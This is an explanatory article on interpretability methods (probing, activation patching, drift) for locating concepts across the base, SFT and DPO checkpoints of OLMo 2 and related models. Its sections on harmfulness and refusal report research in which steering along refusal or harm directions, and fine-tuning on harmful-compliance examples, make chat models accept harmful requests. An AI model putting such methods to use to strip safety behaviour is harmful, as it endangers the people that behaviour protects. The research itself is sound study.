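# How supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation change which layers of a language model carry a concept

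## Layers, token positions and training stages

A language model is a neural network that estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Developers train them in stages, first on a very large body of ordinary text, then on example answers to prompts, and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such networks, try to find the layers at which a model carries a given concept or task, such as that a statement is true or that the user wants an antonym. Some now repeat the search after each training stage to see whether the model carries the concept or task at different layers.

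### The grid of activations

A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. Each layer then computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each token position, meaning each place in the prompt, has its own sum.

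Recording the residual stream after every layer gives a grid of vectors, called activations, with one for each token position at each layer. OLMo 2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers for the model with one billion parameters (1B), and 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers for the 7B model. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore gives 320 activations in the 1B model and 640 in the 7B model.

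Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this output stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a concept found at layer 10 may have come from an earlier layer, such as layer 4.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the update at position *i* and layer *l* is:

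$$x_i^{\mathrm{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{h}\, x_j^{l-1} W^{h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid}})$$

The first equation is attention. Several attention heads *h* work in parallel. Each takes a weighted mix of the activations at positions *j*, transforms it with a learned matrix *W*, and adds the result to position *i*. The second equation is the feed-forward network, which, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes, processes each position independently. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention.

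The condition *j ≤ i* means that a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones, so information in the grid moves only up and to the right. The model produces the next token from the top of the last column, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) observes that only the last position has access to the whole prompt. Information at an earlier position affects the next token only if it passes to a later position in a higher layer. The top-layer activation at any position but the last has no effect on the next token, because no layer remains to pass it on.

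### From base model to preference optimisation

Here, a checkpoint is the set of model weights that developers release after a given training stage. The checkpoint after pretraining is the base model. For OLMo 2 7B, pretraining used 4.05 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, and trained the model only to predict the next token.

The OLMo 2 base model has already been trained on some instructions. Ai2 ends pretraining with a shorter phase on selected data, and about a sixth of the 50-billion-token mix for the 7B model came from FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. Comparing the base model with its successors therefore measures the effect of more and different instruction data, and finding instruction-like structure in the base model would not be very surprising.

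The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developers train the model to imitate example answers to prompts. Training raises the probability of each token of the answer given everything before it. Walsh and colleagues used 939,104 prompts for the 7B and 13B models.

SFT gives the model good answers to copy but no bad ones to avoid. Preference optimisation supplies the contrast: it trains the model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can drop the reward model and train on the answer pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

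$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen reference, normally the SFT checkpoint. Each fraction is an answer's probability under π_θ divided by its probability under π_ref. The loss falls as the preferred answer's fraction grows relative to the rejected answer's. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the fractions' logarithms, scaled by β, into a probability. A larger β corresponds to a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference.

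Training normally starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair. Each update then pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with the largest weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

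The SFT and DPO losses depend only on the model's output probabilities. Training can change weights at any depth to reduce the loss, so experiments are needed to find which layers change.

Walsh and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce the preferences for OLMo 2. They collected answers from a pool of 20 models and from their own SFT models in development, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and they drew the rejected one from the rest. DPO on this data raised the 7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instruction following, from 10.2 to 27.9. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 61.1 to 60.8. We can't tell from these scores whether DPO left the model's internal knowledge alone and changed only its manner, because a small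 change near the top layers and a reorganisation throughout the model could produce the same scores.

The final OLMo 2 "Instruct" checkpoint has gone through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model only when a program can confirm its answer, as in a mathematics problem. Comparing the base model with Instruct therefore measures the combined effect of three kinds of training.

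### Why every stage needs its own checkpoint

Many developers who publish weights release only the final model, or the base model and the final model. Researchers can then see that post-training (everything after pretraining) changed something, but not at which stage. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Only two of the six came with checkpoints for each stage, and in both, Laubrock could trace the change in the answers to supervised fine-tuning.

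OLMo 2 is available at each stage (base, SFT, DPO and Instruct) in four sizes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists similar sequences for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and a shorter one for Zephyr. For Olmo 3, Ai2 also released the data and intermediate checkpoints from every stage, as part of what it calls the "model flow" (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 2 because Ai2 built the SFT model from the base model and the DPO model from the SFT model. All three have the same number of layers, so layer 9 in one has an obvious counterpart in the others. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would not change a transformer's behaviour. Two models trained separately may therefore store the same thing along unrelated directions. But a model that starts from another's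 weights also starts with its directions, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's at least makes sense.

How each checkpoint was trained, and from which parent, needs checking case by case. *Coopshift* (2026) assembled seven families with a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint each, and only four of the seven aligned checkpoints came from DPO. For InternLM2, the obvious candidate for the base was wrong because it had received extra pretraining that the SFT model's actual parent had not. Ai2 had to retrain its first OLMo 2 Instruct models after discovering that their tokeniser handled text differently from the base model's. If two checkpoints tokenise a sentence differently, their grids have different columns and can't be compared cell by cell.

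Even in a clean sequence of checkpoints, a smaller change after DPO than after SFT might reflect the method, the data or the order. The two stages differ in their data as well as their loss, and DPO always comes second. Released checkpoints also give only one snapshot per stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran the OLMo 2 1B recipe and saved the weights every 1,000 updates during SFT and every 500 during DPO, which would let researchers follow a change within a stage.

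### Contrastive pairs

To find a concept in the grid, researchers need contrastive pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept or instruction under study. Bigoulaeva and colleagues give the model an adjective as the query, once after "Given an adjective, state its antonym." and once after "Given an adjective, state its comparative form." For "hot", the right answers are "cold" and "hotter".

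Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which makes this pair of prompts easy to analyse. The prompts are the same up to the word "its", so the activations at those positions are identical at every layer. They first differ at "antonym" and "comparative". The full stop that follows is the instruction-final token, the last token before the query begins. It starts with the same vector in both prompts, so any difference between its activations in the two runs must come from the instruction, through attention to earlier positions. The adjective "hot" cannot contribute because it comes after the full stop.

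The match is imperfect. One instruction is a word longer than the other, which may slightly shift the query's position, and "comparative form" and "antonym" differ in wording as well as in the task they name. A researcher who finds a difference has to show that it comes from the task rather than the wording, for instance by rewording the instructions many times.

### Three meanings of "this layer carries the concept"

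With a contrastive pair and two checkpoints in hand, a researcher can mean three things by saying that a layer carries a concept.

- The concept can be decoded there: a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as input, can tell the antonym prompts from the comparative ones.
- Changing it there changes the answer: if the researcher puts the activation from the comparative run into the antonym run (activation patching), the model answers "hotter" where it would have answered "cold".
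- Activations there differ between checkpoints: on the same prompt, the SFT model's activation at that layer is far from the base model's. This difference is called drift.

Ferrando and colleagues divide interpretability methods into those that decode what activations store and those that locate what is responsible for a prediction. When there is a second checkpoint to compare with, researchers can also measure drift between the two.

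An invented example of a 16-layer model after SFT shows how far apart the three can be. It covers only the instruction-final token. Drift is given as a fraction of the length of the base model's activation.

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Answers that switch after patching | Drift from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 0.05 |
| 11 | 99% | 5% | 0.15 |
| 16 | 96% | 0% | 0.40 |

Suppose that the query positions receive the instruction in layers 5 to 8. Patching the full stop at layer 4, just before this happens, switches most answers. Patching it at layer 11 does almost nothing because the query positions already have the instruction, although the probe is most accurate there and the layers in between have made the two instructions easier to tell apart. Patching at layer 16 cannot work in any model because no later layer uses the result. Drift is still largest at layer 16, because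 SFT has changed which token the model predicts after an instruction. That change is the same for both instructions and has nothing to do with antonyms.

Three researchers could report layer 11, layer 4 and layer 16 as the place where the model carries the instruction, and none of them would have made a measurement error. The difference would become a problem only when they compared their findings on whether training had moved the instruction. For probing and patching, researchers measure each checkpoint separately, and a move means that the peak layer, the one with the highest value, differs between the two checkpoints. Drift has a single peak for the pair of checkpoints. That peak marks where training changed the activations most, but the concept may have stayed in the same layer.

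## Finding a concept by decoding it at each layer

Decoding is the easiest way to look for a concept in the grid, because it needs only labelled prompts and the activations they produce. It doesn't show where the model uses the concept, and nearly all the evidence in this section has that limit.

### From prompts to a curve

The procedure goes as follows.

1. Collect prompts of two classes, such as instructions that ask for an antonym and instructions that ask for a comparative, and hold some of them out for testing.
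2. Choose a token position, for instance the instruction-final token.
3. Run the model on every prompt and store the activation at that position after each layer.
4. At each layer, fit a direction that separates the two classes in the training prompts.
5. Score the held-out prompts along that direction and plot the result against depth.

The simplest direction to fit is the mean difference. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used it to look for harmful intent in 12 small models. At layer *l*, the direction and the score of a prompt *x* are:

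$$w_l = \frac{\mu_l^{+} - \mu_l^{-}}{\lVert \mu_l^{+} - \mu_l^{-} \rVert}, \qquad s_l(x) = x_l \cdot w_l$$

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the two classes, and *x_l* is the activation of the prompt being tested. Dividing by the length of the difference gives *w_l* a length of 1, so the score measures how far the activation lies along *w_l*.

A logistic probe has the same form with a constant added, but it learns its weights:

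$$P(+ \mid x_l) = \sigma(w_l \cdot x_l + b_l)$$

Training adjusts *w_l* and *b_l* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If one dimension differs between the classes on average but also varies widely within each class, a logistic probe can give it less weight, whereas the mean difference ignores the variation. But the probe can overfit, because on a 7B model it has 4,096 weights and researchers often have only a few hundred prompts. Laubrock therefore penalised large weights and chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation within the training data.

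The two usual measures of performance on the held-out prompts are accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of prompts that fall on the correct side of a threshold. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random prompt of the first class scores higher than a random prompt of the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An invented example with activations of only two numbers shows the whole calculation. The threshold lies midway between the two training means.

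| | Layer 3 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training mean, antonym | (4, 4) | (6, 2) |
| Training mean, comparative | (1, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Held-out antonym activations | (4, 3), (1, 2), (3, 5) | (7, 1), (5, 2), (6, 3) |
| Their scores | 4.8, 2.2, 5.8 | 5.0, 2.8, 3.0 |
| Held-out comparative activations | (2, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) | (2, 4), (3, 5), (1, 6) |
| Their scores | 2.8, 0.8, 0.6 | −0.8, −0.6, −2.8 |
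| Threshold | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| AUROC | 8 of 9 pairs, 0.89 | 9 of 9 pairs, 1.00 |

At layer 3, one antonym prompt scores 2.2, which is below both the threshold and the score of one comparative prompt. At layer 9, the classes separate completely. The difference in AUROC comes from only one pair of prompts, so a real comparison would need many more prompts and a significance test.

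The directions at the two layers are perpendicular. Someone who reused the layer 3 direction at layer 9 would get an AUROC of 0.56 and might wrongly conclude that the concept had disappeared. Researchers therefore fit a new direction at each layer. Accuracy can also fall while AUROC stays the same. If a change of format raised all six scores at layer 9 by 4, every prompt would score above the threshold and accuracy would drop to 50%, but the AUROC would still be 1.

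A direction can decode a concept well but have little influence on the model's output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the output of four models responds to a small movement along a direction, for 50 concepts. The response was 26% larger for mean-difference directions than for linear probes, and 38% larger for probes than for random directions. They then restricted the probes to directions that the output is sensitive to. This improved steering (adding the direction to an activation to push the output towards the concept) by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection of the concept fell by only 3%.

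### The choice of token position

Developers fine-tune chat models on prompts wrapped in a template that uses marker tokens to show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's starts. A few of these tokens come between the instruction and the answer. A researcher can probe the end of the instruction, one of the template tokens, or an average over the whole text, and may find a different concept in each case.

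In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template that follows it, using chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both positions can draw on the whole instruction, but when they deleted the template tokens, the models refused fewer harmful requests. Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96% to 59%, and the rates for the other two fell by about 15 and 17 percentage points. This suggested that refusal is determined only at the template tokens.

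An ordinary probe for harmful requests can't test this, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The two concepts nearly always come together. Zhao and colleagues used the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepted, and harmless ones that it refused because they contained a word such as "strangle". At each layer they computed the mean activation of refused harmful requests and the mean of accepted harmless ones, and then measured which of the two each exception resembled more:

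$$s^l(h) = \cos\left(h, \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h, \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right)$$

At the last instruction token, the accepted harmful requests mostly scored above zero and the refused harmless ones below it, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, the signs were reversed and the activations grouped by refusal. The grouping by refusal began in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the tokens just before and between these two positions, but only the last instruction token showed the harmfulness pattern in all three models.

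Zhao and colleagues backed this up with steering, which tests whether changing an activation changes the answer. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". However, they added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole input because it had almost no effect on the instruction tokens alone. I would put more weight on the exceptions, where they treated both positions in the same way.

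Comparing the same harmful and harmless prompts at each layer gives a curve for harmfulness at one token position and a curve mostly for refusal a few tokens later. If SFT changes the second curve, it may have changed how the model refuses without changing how it recognises harm.

The best layer also depends on which positions in the prompt are read. For each way of reading the activations, Llorente-Saguer picked the layer with the highest AUROC on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. One of these ways was max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each activation dimension across all positions in the prompt.

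| Model (post-trained) | Last token, no template | Last token of template | Max-pooling, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 15 | 15 |

In Qwen2.5, the best layer ranges from 12 to 20, a third of the network's 24 layers, even though the weights don't change. If two papers reported layer 12 for a base model and layer 20 for its successor, the difference in position alone could explain the gap. All of these probes scored above 0.95, so low scores don't explain the disagreement.

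Within the same layer, the directions from the last template token and from max-pooling also differed, by about 73°. When Llorente-Saguer removed the template-token direction from the activations, the AUROC at the template token fell by between 0.19 and 0.40, while the max-pooled scores changed by at most 0.02.

Another problem is that base models come without a chat template. One can feed them the template tokens anyway, but a difference from the SFT model at those positions would partly reflect that only the SFT model has learned what the tokens mean. Llorente-Saguer used plain prompts wherever base models were involved, which is the safer choice for any comparison across training stages.

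Averaging over the whole text suits properties such as style, which no single token carries. Laubrock used both this average and the last prompt token to decode whether a human or an AI wrote a text. But averaging also makes individual words very easy to detect. Before the first layer, the mean over a text is the mean of its word vectors, which contains roughly the same information as a table of word counts.

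### What a high score can come from

A high score means that something in the activations separates the two sets of prompts, but the difference may be trivial. Llorente-Saguer took harmful requests from AdvBench, where every prompt ended in a full stop, and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, where almost none ended in punctuation. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark scored above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before doing anything else, but other differences between two datasets are harder to spot, and researchers have several controls for them.

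In a shuffled-label test, the researcher assigns the classes at random and refits the probe. The probe should then score at chance on held-out prompts, as it did in Laubrock's study, with a mean AUROC of 0.50. This result makes it unlikely that test items leaked into the training set or that the probe has enough weights to succeed with any labels. The test can't show whether the probe relies on full stops, because shuffling also breaks the link between full stops and labels.

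Splitting by source prevents a subtler leak. Each of Laubrock's human texts had AI counterparts on the same topic. If versions of one text had appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe might have scored higher by using topic cues, so Laubrock kept all versions of a text on the same side of the split. The same applies to contrastive pairs and to rewordings of one instruction.

In the most revealing control, Laubrock bypassed the network's layers and trained one classifier on the texts' word frequencies and another on the average of their input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer. On short chat messages, the probes two thirds of the way up the network reached a median *d′*, a measure of sensitivity, of 1.35 (an AUROC of about 0.83). The embedding classifier reached 1.48 (about 0.85) and the word-frequency classifier 1.73 (about 0.89). The deeper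 layers may still compute something about authorship beyond vocabulary, but the probe scores give no evidence of it.

A probe at a fixed token, such as a full stop, starts at chance accuracy and improves as soon as attention brings in information from earlier words. A steep rise in accuracy at layer 5 could mean that the model works out the concept at that layer, or only that information about words that indicate the concept reaches the full stop there. The right baseline is a probe on the embeddings of the whole text, because the full stop's embedding contains no information about the other words.

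Finally, one can test the probe on prompts from a different source. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) reports that probes of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream for 55 kinds of harm had a mean accuracy of 0.89 on test data from the original source and 0.60 on other data. Laubrock found that in two Gemma 3 models, probes trained to recognise AI-written newspaper articles generally scored the human-written chat messages as more AI-like than the AI-written ones, with a median *d′* of −0.46 at the last prompt token. The layer where such a probe peaks is therefore the best layer for that collection, and any conclusion about authorship in general would require a second collection.

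### Reducing a curve to one layer

To say whether a concept moved, researchers need to turn each curve into a location. Let *A_l* be the AUROC at layer *l*. Three measures are natural:

- The peak is the layer with the highest *A_l*.
- The onset is the first layer at which *A_l* reaches a set level, such as 0.90.
- The centre of mass is the average layer, weighted by how far each score exceeds chance:

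$$C = \frac{\sum_l l\,(A_l - 0.5)}{\sum_l (A_l - 0.5)}$$

Suppose that an eight-layer model gives these curves before and after SFT (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| SFT | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The curve barely changes between the two checkpoints. The onset stays at layer 3, and the centre of mass moves from 5.24 to 5.25. The peak moves from layer 5 to layer 7, a quarter of the network, but the curve is a plateau near the ceiling from layer 4 upwards, so differences of 0.01 decide which layer is highest. With 50 prompts per class, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.98 is about 0.014 by a common approximation. The errors partly cancel when comparing layers because the prompts are the same, but another 50 prompts could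 easily move the peak.

A concept that is easy to decode from the residual stream at layer 4 will often be easy to decode at layer 8, so plateaus are expected. The onset is more informative on such a curve, but it depends on the chosen level and moves to an earlier layer if training raises all the scores slightly. The centre of mass uses the whole curve but can land on a layer where the concept decodes badly. In the Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference directions fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 and did well only near the two ends, so the centre of mass could easily fall in the middle. A classifier that used the angle of the activation and ignored its length stayed above 0.95 throughout, which shows that the information was present in those layers and that the dip came from the type of classifier.

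Harder prompts keep the scores below the ceiling and make the peak more meaningful. A stricter measure can do the same. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a direction, with mean AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982. At thresholds that falsely flagged 1% of harmless prompts, one method detected 71% of harmful prompts and the other 80%. But this measure needs a large test set, because with 50 harmless prompts a single false alarm is already a 2% rate.

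### A new layer for each checkpoint, or one layer for all

With several checkpoints, a researcher can search for the best layer in each one or use the same layer for all of them. A new search for each checkpoint can detect a move, but when accuracy is similar across neighbouring layers, noise can shift the peak by two layers within one model, and a shift like that between checkpoints will look like an effect of training. The search also needs its own validation prompts, separate from those used to report the result, to avoid inflated scores.

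Using the same layer for every checkpoint makes the activations easier to compare, since one can measure how a direction at layer 15, for example, changed from one checkpoint to the next. But it favours the checkpoint used to choose the layer. Laubrock avoided this bias when comparing models by reporting the probe at two thirds of each network's depth.

In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi followed one layer of Olmo 3 7B through training. They used 39 checkpoints, from the random starting weights through pretraining to the base, SFT, DPO and Instruct models. For each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violation, they computed the mean-difference direction between up to 1,000 harmful training prompts and an equal number of harmless ones from Alpaca. They used layer 15 for every checkpoint because it had the highest AUROC for harm in general when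 they tried every layer of the Instruct model. They don't specify the token position, so given Zhao and colleagues' results, it is unclear how much of the direction is harmfulness and how much is refusal.

The starting weights were a very good control, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about harm. Yet the directions scored around 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, probably because even random weights represent different words differently. When Pace and colleagues had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words, the early scores for some kinds of harm fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but violence and privacy stayed near the ceiling. Scores began near chance and climbed with training only when the harmless test prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones, with the same sentence structure. Paraphrasing those copies brought back the high early scores, so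 differences in sentence structure had also helped the directions separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

With shuffled labels, the mean AUROC over 20 runs was 0.51, close to the expected 0.5. Surprisingly, individual runs varied widely at later checkpoints, and some scored high by accident, so a single shuffled run would have been a poor control.

*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* compares the directions from every pair of checkpoints by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Its main result on the effect of each training stage is that the directions changed most between the base model and SFT, while the SFT, DPO and Instruct directions stayed close together. All seven kinds of harm followed nearly the same pattern. In a separate measure, the mean activation of harmless prompts shifted at the same checkpoints as the harmful means.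 This suggests that the activations changed generally, with little change specific to harm. Pace and colleagues caution that they don't know how many training steps separate the base and SFT checkpoints, so the size of that change may partly reflect the amount of training between them.

They also steered the Instruct model with directions from six checkpoints. Directions from about 100,000 pretraining steps onwards predictably changed how often it refused, and those taken after post-training did so at smaller steering strengths. This is evidence that the later directions influence behaviour, though they again tested only one layer.

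These measurements at layer 15 cannot show whether a concept has moved between layers. Suppose that harm first becomes decodable at layer 12 in the base model and at layer 6 in the SFT model. The residual stream carries the information up to layer 15 in both models, so the probe there scores about the same. If harm instead became decodable only at layer 18 in the base model, the score at layer 15 would rise after SFT. Training would seem to have strengthened the concept, when it had actually moved it to an earlier layer. The large change of direction between base and SFT is also ambiguous, because a change in any of the first 15 layers could have caused it.

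Averaging over layers also hides a concept's move from some layers to others. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but the harmfulness score at the last instruction token hardly changed. That score is a mean over all layers, so it would also have stayed about the same if the signal had weakened in some layers and strengthened in others.

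Fitting the directions at every layer of every checkpoint would at least show where harm can be decoded at each stage. This would take little extra compute, because a single run of the model already produces the activations at all layers.

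## Finding a task by patching activations: instructions in OLMo 2

A probe can show that the activation at the end of an instruction differs between a request for an antonym and a request for a comparative, but not whether the model can use the difference. Activation patching tests this by finding the layers where changing the activation changes the answer.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used patching to test whether a model prepares for a task as soon as it has read the instruction, or only after it has also read the query. Earlier studies mostly examined the end of the prompt. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short instructions. A function vector is a compact summary of a task that makes a model perform the task in a new prompt that doesn't mention it. But by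 the end of a prompt the model has also read the query, so a summary found there could have formed either before or after the model read the query.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that models inferring a task from examples build transferable summaries of it only when they need them. That study mostly changed one token at one layer, which may miss a task that is spread over several tokens or layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues instead use instructions and often change two layers at once.

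### Three runs of the model

Take the query "hot" and the instruction to state an adjective's antonym.

1. Run the full prompt, with the instruction followed by the query, and store the activation of the instruction-final token (here a full stop) after each layer.
2. Run the query after a single filler token. The model now has no instruction to follow.
3. Run the filler and the query again, but at a chosen layer replace the filler's activation with the stored activation of the full stop. The layers above continue from there.

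With *p* for the instruction, *s* for the filler, *q* for the query and *F* for the model, the three runs are:

$$y^{\mathrm{full}} = F(p\,q), \qquad y^{\mathrm{bare}} = F(s\,q), \qquad y^{\mathrm{patch}}_l = F\left(s\,q;\; x_s^{l} \leftarrow x_{\mathrm{inst}}^{l,\,\mathrm{full}}\right)$$

To patch two layers, the researcher replaces the activations at both in the same run. All three runs use the same checkpoint; patching between checkpoints is a separate experiment.

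The third run contains none of the instruction's words, so the query positions can get information about the task only from the patched vector, in the layers above the patch. If the patch makes "cold" more likely, the full stop's activation must contain information about the instruction that the model can use. The model must have computed this information before reading the query.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction denoising. It copies an activation from an intact prompt into a damaged one to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies from the damaged prompt into the intact one to test whether the activation is necessary. The two can give different results here because, in the full prompt, the query positions can also attend directly to the word "antonym", so replacing the activation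 at the full stop might do little harm. Bigoulaeva and colleagues used only denoising. Their results show that the full stop can supply the instruction, but the model may normally get it from elsewhere as well.

The choice of damaged prompt also matters, because patching finds only the activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Here the difference is the whole instruction, so a patch could help by conveying "antonym" or by conveying that a one-word answer should follow. Copying the full stop from the comparative prompt into the antonym prompt would isolate the task better, since both prompts ask for a single word.

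### Reciprocal rank and logits

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured the effect of a patch on the correct answer *a* in two ways, through its rank *r* among all tokens and through its logit *z*:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{rank}} = \frac{1}{r_{\mathrm{patch}}(a)} - \frac{1}{r_{\mathrm{bare}}(a)}, \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{logit}} = z_{\mathrm{patch}}(a) - z_{\mathrm{bare}}(a)$$

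The fraction 1/*r* is the reciprocal rank. It is 1 if the answer is the model's first choice, 0.5 if it is the second, and close to 0 if it is far down the list. If "cold" comes 40th after the filler and 4th after the patch, the reciprocal rank rises from 0.025 to 0.25, a gain of 0.225.

This measure is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. A rise from 2nd to 1st place adds 0.5, whereas a rise from 1,000th to 100th adds only 0.009, even though the patch may have had a larger effect in the second case.

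The logit shows changes at any rank, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that a patched activation with a large norm (length) can raise the logits of all tokens together. For example, adding 8 to every logit would give a Δ_logit of 8 without changing any token's probability or rank. The researchers therefore relied mainly on reciprocal rank to locate the instruction.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a third measure, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. For the query "hot", that could be the logit of "cold" minus that of "hotter". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, whether it raises every logit or only those of adjectives. Heimersheim and Nanda call this measure the logit difference, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues use that name for the change in one answer's logit between two runs. The measure can still mislead, because a patch that only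 disrupts the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so appear to help.

### Eight tasks and six checkpoints

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 in two sizes, 1B (16 layers) and 7B (32 layers). Four of their tasks form two contrastive pairs, and the other four come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

| Group | Task | Query | Expected answer |
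|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Antonym | An adjective | Its opposite |
| Adjectives | Comparative | An adjective | Its comparative form |
| Animals | Colour | An animal | Its most typical colour |
| Animals | Can fly | An animal | "yes" or "no" |
| BIG-bench | Metaphor | A metaphor and an interpretation | Y if the interpretation is right, otherwise N |
| BIG-bench | Implicature | A short exchange | Y if the reply amounts to a yes, otherwise N |
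| BIG-bench | Object counting | A sentence that lists objects | Their number |
| BIG-bench | Sarcasm | Two statements | The letter of the sarcastic one |

A model that can't follow an instruction may have no useful summary of it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore checked how often each model gave the right kind of answer, such as a colour for an animal, even if it was the wrong colour. Most models did so more than half the time on most tasks.

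For each task, they patched 100 prompts at each layer alone and at each pair of layers, which makes 136 patches per prompt in the 1B model and 528 in the 7B model. In the 1B model, they also patched three layers at once.

### The best layers in the 1B model

Bigoulaeva and colleagues number the layers from 0, so the 1B model has layers 0 to 15. Layer 15 is a useful check because patching the filler in the top layer can't affect the answer, and in the rank results it adds nothing. For antonyms in the SFT model, patching layer 3 gains 0.14 with or without layer 15. The table below gives the highest average gains in reciprocal rank. It leaves out pairs with layer 15, since they are effectively single-layer patches.

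| Task (1B) | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | (1, 14) 0.16; 1 alone 0.14 | 3 alone 0.14; (3, 14) 0.14 | (3, 14) 0.13; 3 alone 0.11 |
| Comparative | 1 alone 0.08; (1, 14) 0.08 | 0 alone 0.08; (0, 14) 0.07 | 0 alone 0.07; (0, 14) 0.07 |
| Colour | (6, 13) 0.15; (6, 7) 0.14 | (3, 13) 0.11; (5, 13) 0.11 | (0, 13) 0.12; (5, 13) 0.12 |
| Can fly | (4, 8) 0.17; (3, 8) 0.15 | (3, 7) 0.05 | (3, 7) 0.04 |
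| Metaphor | 4 alone 0.13; (4, 5) 0.13 | 0.00 | (1, 3) 0.01 |
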